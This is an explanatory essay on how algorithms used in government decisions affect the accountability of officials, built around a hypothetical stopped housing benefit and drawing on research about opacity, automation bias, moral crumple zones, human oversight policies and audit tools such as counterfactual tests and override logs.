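# Algorithms and the accountability of government decision-makers

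## What accountability requires of an official who decides with an algorithm

In algorithmic decision-making, governments use computer programs to recommend or make decisions about people, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, whether a child protection worker should visit a home, or whether a migrant may stay. Some programs apply rules that civil servants wrote by hand, and others find patterns in old case files. An official usually still signs the decision and remains accountable for it, but scholars disagree about how much that accountability is worth. Some argue that officials end up answering for choices they neither made nor understood, while others argue that software can make official decisions more consistent and easier to check.

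In an imaginary case, a woman receives a housing benefit, and overnight a program at the benefits agency flags her claim as likely fraud. In the morning a caseworker (a front-line worker who handles individual cases) opens the file, sees the flag and stops the payment. The woman says she has done nothing wrong. Her rent is due on Friday, and she wants someone to answer for the stopped payment.

### Accountability as a relationship

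Research on algorithms in government relies heavily on a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever can demand the account, such as a supervisor, a court, an audit office, a parliament, or an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies.

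Suppose the woman goes to the ombudsman. The caseworker must tell the ombudsman what happened and, because something may have gone wrong, justify it. The ombudsman can then question the account, for example by asking whether anyone looked at her bank statements or only at the flag. Next, the ombudsman reaches a judgement, perhaps that the agency had no good ground to stop the money. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others write "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people their money back, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman's report may lead parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. But if no consequences are possible, the caseworker is only passing on information.

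This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes several things that people often call accountability. If the agency published the fraud program's code, that would be transparency, which would help a forum but would not by itself make anyone answer to it. If the agency ordered its staff to stop every flagged payment, that would be control, and again nobody would have to give an account to a forum.

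Moral responsibility depends on what a person did and could have done, whether or not anyone asks them to explain it. A caseworker who stops a payment out of spite is responsible even if no one complains. People can also be accountable for harm they did not cause. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that an actor may be accountable because of a position in a hierarchy, an ability to explain, or simply wealth. The paper also links accountability to responsibility. It treats whoever causes harm through faulty action as a candidate for the role of accountable actor, and holds that whoever suffers the harm deserves a place in the forum, the group to which that actor must answer. On that view, the agency owes an account to the person whose payment was wrongly stopped.

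Legal liability is narrower still, because it covers only whether the law can make a person or body pay compensation or suffer a penalty. That is one kind of consequence, imposed in one kind of forum. In *Public Accountability* (2005), Bovens notes that most European countries exempt all public bodies from criminal liability. Those bodies must still answer to auditors and parliaments.

### What produced the flag

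How good an answer the caseworker can give depends partly on the kind of program. With business rules, people encode law or policy as explicit if-then statements, such as "if the tax record shows more income than the claimant declared, flag the claim." A caseworker can in principle trace the flag back to the rule. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports that such rules typically go wrong because they misstate the legislation, don't cover a situation that arises, or become so numerous that staff can no longer follow how they interact. A readable rule can also be unfair. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

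To build a machine-learning model, the agency supplies old files with their outcomes, and a program finds which combinations of features went with fraud. The model then scores new claims accordingly. No official wrote down the rule that makes the woman look suspicious. If earlier investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, the model may reproduce that focus, and its scores are less reliable for people in unusual circumstances. Rystrøm and colleagues divide these models by whether an expert can read what they have learned. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, is a logistic regression, a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. Auditors can't read a large neural network this way, so they have to test it by feeding it cases and watching the results.

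Language-model assistants are the newest kind of algorithm in ordinary office use. They produce text on request, and an outside company has usually trained them for general purposes. A caseworker might ask one whether a file suggests undeclared work and get back a fluent paragraph that could be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The same technology can also act in steps, as an "agent" that might request the woman's records, compare them and suspend her payment. The forum would then have to examine the whole sequence of actions.

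The program's role in the decision is separate from its type. In decision support, the algorithm makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person considering the case, as it would if the woman's payment had stopped at midnight. Official language often doesn't distinguish the two. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) uses "automated decision-making" for technologies that only assist. The Law Commission of England and Wales likewise includes systems with varying degrees of human input. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, it sees an underlying difficulty in that public law developed to hold human officials to account, not automated systems. In practice, decision support can also come close to full automation, as when a caseworker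 confirms two hundred flags without opening a file.

### Explanations for the official, reasons for the claimant

There are two kinds of "why" when the payment stops. The first is an explanation, for the caseworker, of why the program flagged the claim. It might be a list of the features that counted most, such as two changes of bank account in a year, or a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for no flag to appear. The second is the set of reasons the agency gives the woman, meaning the facts and rules that are supposed to justify stopping her money. Many legal systems require agencies to give such reasons.

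An accurate explanation can be useless as a reason. The woman's score may have moved because she changed banks twice, but changing banks breaks no rule. "Your employer reported wages in March that you did not declare" is a reason, because she can dispute the wages or show that she declared them, and a tribunal can check. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes this distinction for credit scoring using two terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery (how a result came about) and the context of justification (what supports it). Górski argues that a right to explanation protects people only if it includes the legal justification as well as the technical account. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show why the decision is right. Either way, the explanation only indicates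 where to look, and the caseworker has to find out whether anything is wrong before writing the letter.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes the Prepare and Match programme at Sweden's public employment service. The caseworker sees an automated recommendation with a ranked list of ten factors, while the jobseeker receives the decision in a letter.

The same language model can assess a person's file and draft the letter explaining the decision. The reasons it gives may read like an official's without reflecting the basis for its recommendation. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, argues that in many cases a human should therefore have to state the reasons, in response to the arguments that the affected person raises.

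### Who would have to answer for the stopped payment

The caseworker is the nearest person to ask, but each of the others in the table could also truthfully say something about the woman's case if they had the knowledge and powers their answer would require.

| Who | A question they could face | What they would need to know | What they would need to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Why did you stop this payment? | What the flag rested on, how often such flags are wrong, what the claimant says | Time to check the file, authority to keep paying |
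| Manager | Why does your team stop payments on a flag alone? | How often staff reject flags, how many stops fail on appeal | Caseloads, training, instructions to staff |
| Software supplier | Why did the program flag her? | Data, design, test results, how the agency uses the program | Changes to the program, access to results from real cases |
| Minister | Why did the government adopt this program and keep it running? | Error rates, complaints, legal advice | Policy, money, the power to suspend the program |

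The last two columns draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In government decisions, human oversight means that a person must review an algorithm's output in individual cases or be able to reject it. Sterz and colleagues argue that this person needs four things to reduce risks: the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. A forum can summon a caseworker who lacks them, but it will get a poor answer, and blaming the caseworker will look unfair.

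An official may have the formal power to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Sterz and colleagues call an option that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists opportunity, capability and resources among the requirements for stopping or overriding a system. If overriding the flag takes a caseworker forty minutes and a supervisor's signature, and each file is allotted ten minutes, it is hard to say that the caseworker is free to override it, even though the option works.

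The manager answers to the agency's leadership and calls the caseworker to account, so the person who asks why nobody checked the bank statements may be the person who set the ten minutes. The supplier is outside this chain of command and may owe an account only to the agency, under a contract. Cooper and colleagues revive an older term, "ownership without liability", for the software industry's habit of keeping the rights to a product while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A language model may involve several suppliers, each with only partial control. Bovens found a tendency in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands to restrict ministers' accountability to matters they personally knew about and could influence, which gives a minister some reason not to ask about error rates.

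All four may have a defence. The caseworker followed the flag, the manager followed policy, the supplier met the specification and nobody told the minister. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with it: treat the agency as a single actor, hold whoever is at the top answerable, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest way to assign blame, but it is also the most demanding, since somebody has to reconstruct who did what. *Accountability Capture* (2025) interprets Bovens to mean that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. In the woman's case, a useful record would show what the caseworker saw on the screen that morning as well as the decision to press "stop".

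### Counting the errors that get through

The caseworker is supposed to catch the program's mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows what that takes. In the usual definitions, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out, over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Suppose every recommendation has two possible values, stop or pay. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the caseworker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones that the caseworker accepts. A final decision can be correct in two ways: the caseworker accepts a right recommendation, or rejects a wrong one and so lands on the only other answer. Adding the two gives

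final accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

which is the same accounting, in other symbols, as in Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

If the program is right on 85% of 1,000 claims (*p* = 0.85), it makes 850 right recommendations and 150 wrong ones. A caseworker who accepts 90% of the right ones (*a* = 0.90) and rejects 60% of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.60) decides 765 + 60 = 825 claims correctly, or 82.5%. Because the caseworker also rejects 85 right recommendations, this is less accurate than accepting every recommendation unread, which would give 85%.

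This caseworker has some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rejecting 40% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the right ones. But right recommendations are so much more common that the mistaken rejections outnumber the errors caught. With *a* still at 0.90, *b* would have to fall below about 0.43 for the review to improve on the program by this measure. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong advice at all, so that *a* equals *b*, can never expect to beat the program alone if it is right more than half the time.

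For oversight, *b* is the most important number. Raising *a* to 1 without changing *b* increases accuracy to 91%, but 90 wrong recommendations still go through. Halving *b* to 0.30 with *a* at 0.90 brings accuracy to only 87%, but reduces the number that go through to 45. An agency that looks only at accuracy would prefer the first change, even though the woman needs the second if her flag was a mistake. A human check exists for the cases where the program is wrong, and a high *b* means that it mostly fails in those cases. One possible cause is automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated source despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, which experimenters have tried to detect among officials.

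In a fraud case, the formula gives equal weight to honest people whom the program wrongly flags and fraudsters whom it wrongly clears, but caseworkers may see only the flags. If 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent and the program is right about 85% of each group, it flags 85 fraudulent claims and 135 honest ones, so 61% of the flags are wrong. A caseworker's acceptance of a recommendation also doesn't show that it influenced the decision, because the caseworker might have stopped the payment from the file alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first view already matched the advice.

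## The case that algorithms undermine the accountability of officials

The caseworker who stopped the woman's housing benefit may have to explain the decision to an ombudsman. Critics of algorithms in government expect that explanation to be less valuable than one from a caseworker who decided without a program. Their reasons rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

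### Decisions that the official cannot explain

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) starts from Bovens's definition of accountability and divides the process into the stages of information, explanation and consequences. Busuioc argues that machine-learning models cause problems at each stage, and that these carry over into the next.

Officials may lack information about how an algorithm works. A neural network may pick out features that no person would recognise, and the company that sells a simpler model may keep it secret. Even a public model can be too large to follow. If hundreds of features contribute to a score, a judge who can look up every weight still can't tell whether the score makes sense.

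An official without this information cannot give the reasons for a decision based on the score. Some software is meant to explain an opaque model by approximating it with a simpler one, but the simpler model may rely on different variables. Designers also have to choose between conflicting goals, such as definitions of fairness that no single risk score can satisfy at once. An official who doesn't know that designers made such a choice can't defend it to a forum.

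People who can't find out why a decision went against them struggle to show that it was wrong, and the agency doesn't receive complaints that would have alerted it to a fault. Busuioc warns that the human reviewer then becomes a "hollow check".

Busuioc's main example is the criminal case *State v. Loomis*. At sentencing, a Wisconsin judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The judge sentenced the defendant to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant saw it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still found no breach of due process.

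COMPAS uses 137 features, but Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well. Busuioc therefore recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions. Busuioc also holds officials responsible, arguing that managers should buy only tools that let their staff give reasons, and that caseworkers who rely on a tool should know broadly how it works and where it is likely to fail. Because Busuioc is criticizing a kind of software, much of the criticism does not apply to an agency that uses a short set of readable rules.

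The argument also assumes that officials base their decisions on the recommendation. If the caseworker checks the file and finds undeclared wages, those wages are the reason to give the ombudsman, whatever triggered the flag. A judge can't check a COMPAS score this way, because it predicts what the defendant may do in the future. Opacity therefore harms accountability most where officials act on predictions that they can't check against facts. Even there, the argument would be in doubt if courts and ombudsmen accepted the reasons of officials with opaque models as often as those of officials with readable models.

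### Secrecy that suits the agency

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) think that writers on the subject make too much of technical opacity. An agency decides how opaque its algorithm will be when it chooses one, and readable models often perform nearly as well as unreadable ones. Even with an unreadable model, the agency can disclose what it built the model to predict and what data it used. Cofone and Strandburg are more interested in deliberate opacity, where someone could disclose more but decides not to.

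The effect of algorithms on officials' accountability can be analysed as a principal-agent problem, an idea from economics. In such a problem, one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are the agencies that run decision systems and, in many settings, private firms.

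An agency's interests can first diverge from the public's when somebody designs the program. No program can directly measure whether a claimant is honest, so it must use a stand-in, which Cofone and Strandburg call a proxy. The agency may prefer a cheap proxy whose mistakes harm other people. It may also worry too much about mistakes that make the news, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, and too little about less visible ones, such as detaining people unnecessarily.

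The agency's interests diverge from the public's a second time when outsiders ask to see the program. Disclosure exposes the agency to criticism and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to the public. The agency can reply that publication would help people obtain results they don't deserve, or would reveal a supplier's trade secrets. Either claim may be true, but an agency hiding a bad program would give the same reply, and outsiders have trouble telling which agencies are doing so.

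To get round this, Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at error rates, which an agency can publish without helping cheats or competitors. Suppose a fraud program wrongly flags 15% of honest claimants and misses only 2% of fraudulent ones. The agency may have a good reason for that balance, or it may fear headlines about fraud more than complaints from claimants. Under their proposal, if the errors were strongly lopsided or differed greatly between social groups, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency could rebut by justifying the pattern.

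The pattern suggests self-interest but does not prove it, since a legislature might have wanted exactly that balance of errors. The suspicion would weaken if secretive agencies' errors were no more lopsided than those of open agencies, or if claimants did learn to cheat programs whose workings an agency had published. In any case, it concerns the people who commission and design the program, since the caseworker may know as little about it as the claimant does.

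### Discretion that moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) asked who those people answer to long before machine learning became common in government. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they traced how computers changed agencies that process thousands of similar cases. They began with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals with the public in person and has real discretion over how a rule applies.

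Dutch student grants once depended heavily on officials' judgement. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw students arrive by car and concluded that they could pay for their own education. Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each automated step required the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decisions. A person considered the application only if the student objected.

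Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into code, because someone still had to decide what a vague term meant and which records to link. The designers of the student grants system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

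Most accountability safeguards developed around the individual decision, which a superior signed, the citizen could object to and a court could review. These safeguards do not necessarily reach designers who never handle a case but whose definitions determine the outcome of thousands. Bovens and Zouridis ask of these designers, "To whom are they accountable?" The caseworker can still be asked to answer for a decision, but somebody else fixed its content earlier.

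Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the question in *Automated Discretion* (2020), using newer Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of child benefit cases without an official. Computers also decided about 90% of some 11 million income tax returns a year. In both systems the decision rules had become so entangled with decades of older software that even IT experts could not separate them. The tax decision also fixed a citizen's official income, which went into a national database that other agencies used for means-tested schemes, so one wrong entry could affect several payments. In some systems, staff could not delete a decision code that an agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

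The chapter also contains some of the best evidence against its thesis. It cites Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that front-line staff in heavily automated agencies still had room for interpretation, which the computer system concealed. Software engineers may propose a new link between databases, but a minister or senior manager must approve it, so someone with formal authority can still be called to account. Zouridis and colleagues reply that overall political control of IT specialists remains quite limited.

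Bovens and Zouridis also cast doubt on the argument's starting point when they write that external accountability was largely absent in the Netherlands up to and including the 1980s, when street-level officials had most discretion. If so, the student whose grant depended on sewing had little chance of getting a proper account either. The argument holds only if designers make policy and forums question them less than they questioned the officials whose discretion the designers took over. In the ruling on travel expenses, a forum did examine a designer's choice, and if such rulings were common the argument would be much weaker. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their claim to large agencies that apply detailed rules to routine cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

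### Officials who feel less responsible

Even an official with full information and real discretion might stop feeling responsible. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that psychologically distances people from the harm their actions cause. The paper is mostly about weapons, but one example, a hospital program called APACHE, is closer to office work. Hospitals use APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile, though its designers meant it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff who have seen it make accurate recommendations will start to follow it by default and feel that the computer decided to turn off the life support.

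One premise is that people find it easier to do harm from a distance. Cummings cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. 70% refused when they could see that person, compared with 35% when they could not. The other premise is that people treat computers as able to share the blame. In one set of interviews, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

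A caseworker who stops a payment on a screen is at some distance from the tenant and can blame the program. If the decision doesn't feel like their own, the caseworker has less reason to check the bank statements and will have less to tell the ombudsman afterwards.

This evidence is rather indirect. Milgram's experiments on distance and obedience involved no software giving advice, and none of the evidence comes from a benefits office. Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility that designers should consider. The paper also cites an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants overlooked fewer problems and followed fewer wrong prompts, which suggests that a demanding forum can offset at least some of the deference that the buffer would encourage. The idea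 of a moral buffer would look doubtful if officials who receive recommendations felt as responsible as colleagues who decide alone, and checked their files as carefully.

### Officials who take the blame

People who feel less responsible for a decision can still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public and the press blamed a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

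At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room gave no direct reading of the water level, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to "human error" in a front-page headline.

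Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish is most interested in the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot can have failed after a bad handover. A benefits agency could set up something similar with a rule that staff may override any flag its program raises. Responsibility for a mistaken flag would then fall on the person who didn't override it.

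*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man, who was Black, after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who put such a system into use, bore more of the responsibility.

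The operators in all of these cases made mistakes, so some of the blame was fair, and it is hard to say how much was excessive. Elish also chose famous accidents, which can't show how often operators are blamed too much. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians were the people closest to the machine, but the lawsuits were against the manufacturer and the newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. Benefits staff may therefore receive less of the blame if a program's errors emerge slowly, through appeals and audits. If inquiries and newspapers regularly traced errors past the caseworker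 to the supplier or minister, that would count against applying Elish's idea to government.

The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone are easy to confuse because both concern the responsibility of the person nearest the machine. Cummings predicts that officials will feel less responsible, and Elish predicts that other people will blame them more than their control warrants. Both could be true of the same caseworker, who might think the program made the decision and then lose their job over it. Experimenters have since tested felt responsibility and public blame separately. Together, the two ideas make it harder to choose a remedy, because questioning caseworkers more strictly might make them feel more responsible but would also add to the unfair blame if they have little control over the program.

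### Oversight that reassures without protecting

Governments usually answer such worries by requiring human oversight. Green examined 41 policy documents that require it for government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The documents take three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
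|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors have full discretion over decisions on screening child welfare calls | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
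| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the suggested ingredients seldom improve decisions |

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have often overridden their risk tools, but typically to detain people the tool recommended for release, and these overrides were often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Green partly blames the task itself. An agency adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

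The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes poor tools look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect but allowed its use because judges keep their discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult it if it may not change any. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

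Green adds that even reliable reviewers would not fully fix the second flaw, because people would still focus on them instead of on the leaders who chose the system. Green prefers to make agencies justify a tool publicly before they adopt it.

Several American states are now writing rules for public-sector AI. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) credits Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana with real progress but warns against confusing "human presence with human judgment". Spatola, a social psychologist, adds that oversight may weaken over time. In Spatola's research, people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors. If officials behave the same way, an agency that tests its reviewers only in the first month will overestimate how well they catch errors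 later.

Some evidence points the other way, and Green reports part of it. An evaluation of Allegheny County's tool found that staff overrode many of its erroneous scores. Green also treats whether oversight can be improved as an open empirical question, and mentions experiments in which people did better if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's. The first flaw would disappear if caseworkers with normal caseloads regularly caught wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones.

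The second is harder to test. Green infers it from official statements and court rulings, and did not measure whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse tools or keep them longer. Evidence that agencies track how often staff override a tool, and withdraw tools that staff keep having to correct, would suggest that human review can expose faulty tools as well as provide an excuse for using them.

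## The case that algorithms support the accountability of officials

Defenders of algorithms in government compare them with caseworkers deciding on their own. If a caseworker had stopped the woman's housing benefit on a hunch, the ombudsman would have had little evidence beyond what the caseworker chose to write down. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, note that human administration also has well-documented errors and biases, and advise agencies to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the status quo. By that standard, an opaque program weakens accountability only if officials were easier to hold to account without it.

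### What people know about human decisions

Most people feel that they understand how another person makes decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested that feeling in *The Human Black-Box*, using three online experiments with about 400 respondents each. In the first, some respondents read about a judge who estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend if released on parole, and others read about an algorithm that does the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the judge at 5.35 on average and of the algorithm at 3.96. Respondents who had to explain the process in detail before rating it gave averages of 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm, so most of the gap disappeared once people discovered how little they could explain. The other two experiments, about recruiters and radiologists, had similar results, although respondents who explained the process first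 still felt that they understood the recruiter somewhat better than the algorithm (3.74 against 2.94).

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does something similar. In another experiment, they told some respondents that predicting reoffending is easy and others that it is very hard. Those who were told it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge by more, but the information did not significantly affect how respondents rated the algorithm.

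The experiments suggest that people's comfort with human decisions is poor evidence that those decisions are transparent. They can't show that judges are as opaque as COMPAS, because the respondents were members of the public who had no information about how either the judge or the algorithm worked.

Officials may not know their own reasons either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites psychological research in which people made up reasons for their choices afterwards, and an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. A manager asked later why one applicant got an interview will give an answer, but nobody can check whether it was the real reason.

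Still, an ombudsman can question a caseworker, compare the answers with the file and hear the caseworker admit a mistake. Defenders of algorithms therefore need to show that a program gives overseers evidence at least as useful as what they learn by questioning an official.

### Rules that an agency has to write down

A caseworker can look for "suspicious" claims without ever saying what that means, but the designers of a machine-learning model have to be specific. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the designers must choose an outcome to predict, the information the model may use and the past cases it learns from. Somebody must also set the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A forum can ask about each of these choices. Their main example is hiring, but the same choices arise in a benefits office.

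Using a chatbot can force officials to put a criterion into words. In 2025, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body under President Trump, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how they fed descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE used the answers to terminate more than 1,400 grants. A lawsuit revealed the prompt and the answers, and in May 2026 a federal court ruled the terminations unconstitutional. If officials had read the descriptions themselves, they might have applied the same test without leaving a record of it.

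An agency can also test a model before it affects anyone's payment, by running it on old cases kept out of the training data and counting the mistakes. Once the model is in use, the agency can rerun a disputed case with one detail changed. Suppose the program that flagged the woman adds up points and flags any claim that scores 45 or more. She gets 15 points for each of two changes of bank account, 10 for a recent move and 25 for her neighbourhood.

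| Version of her claim | Bank changes | Recent move | Neighbourhood | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she filed it | 30 | 10 | 25 | 65 | Yes |
| One bank change instead of two | 15 | 10 | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| No recent move | 30 | 0 | 25 | 55 | Yes |
| A neighbourhood that scores no points | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 | No |

The program would not have flagged her if she had lived somewhere else and everything else had been the same. An auditor could repeat this test, changing only the address, on every claim from the past year and count the people the program flagged only because of where they lived. Nobody can run this test on a caseworker, who may sincerely say the address didn't matter even if it did.

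The test has limits. If the program doesn't use nationality as an input, changing the woman's nationality will not change her score, but her neighbourhood may still act as a proxy for it. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a model that excludes race or sex may still rely on such a proxy, so an auditor also has to compare results across groups. Re-running the program reproduces only the flag, and the caseworker's decision to stop the payment is still hard to repeat. With a commercial chatbot, even the flag may not be reproducible, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day and the supplier may have replaced the model.

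The main objection is that this testing is useless to people who can't access the program. Eric Loomis, for example, could not change one answer and see whether his COMPAS score changed. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this objection. They want the law to require that training data and other components be stored and open to examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

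*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that agencies should be able to prove they applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case, which it calls procedural regularity. This would partly address the problem of secrecy. Publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for such proof. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and the code of a machine-learning system shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned. Publication also would not prove to a person affected by a decision that the agency used the published program in their case.

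One tool they recommend is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before the agency starts using a program, it publishes a string of characters computed from the program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but if the agency later gives a court a different version, the string won't match. With a second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, the agency can show that a result came from the committed program without revealing the program. Balkinization's *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a shorter account of the work, suggests starting from what the reviewers need to know. That might be an "invariant", a fact about the program that holds whatever the input, for example that nationality can never raise a claimant's score.

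Kroll and colleagues concede that an agency can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. They also argue that designers must build accountability in from the start, because tools added to a finished system are much weaker. An agency that wanted secrecy for the self-interested reasons Cofone and Strandburg describe could keep it by leaving those tools out of the original design.

### Overrides as evidence

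When an agency stores its program's recommendations alongside its officials' decisions, anyone with access can see where they differ. Suppose an agency randomly divides 400 flagged claims equally between two caseworkers, and one overrides 20 flags while the other overrides 90. A manager can pull the files where each caseworker disagreed with the program and ask why, which would not be possible with a record of the decisions alone. If an audit finds that most of the 90 claimants were honest, the first caseworker would have to explain overriding so few flags, since the claims were assigned at random.

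Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that overrides bring human ambiguity back into the process, but note that with proper regulation an investigator can see exactly when they happened. Some of the best evidence against human oversight depends on such records. Detecting the racial pattern in American judges' overrides, for example, required both the algorithm's score and the judge's decision.

A log records what appeared on the caseworker's screen, but not what the caseworker thought about. If one caseworker accepts a flag after an hour with the bank statements and another accepts one without opening the file, the log may contain the same entry for both. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that organisations often keep the evidence and the outcome of a decision but not the step between them. Brandes made three sample decision records and tested automatic checks on damaged copies.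 The basic check caught every copy with a required field missing but accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for challenging the decision were all blank, and a false record could pass every check.

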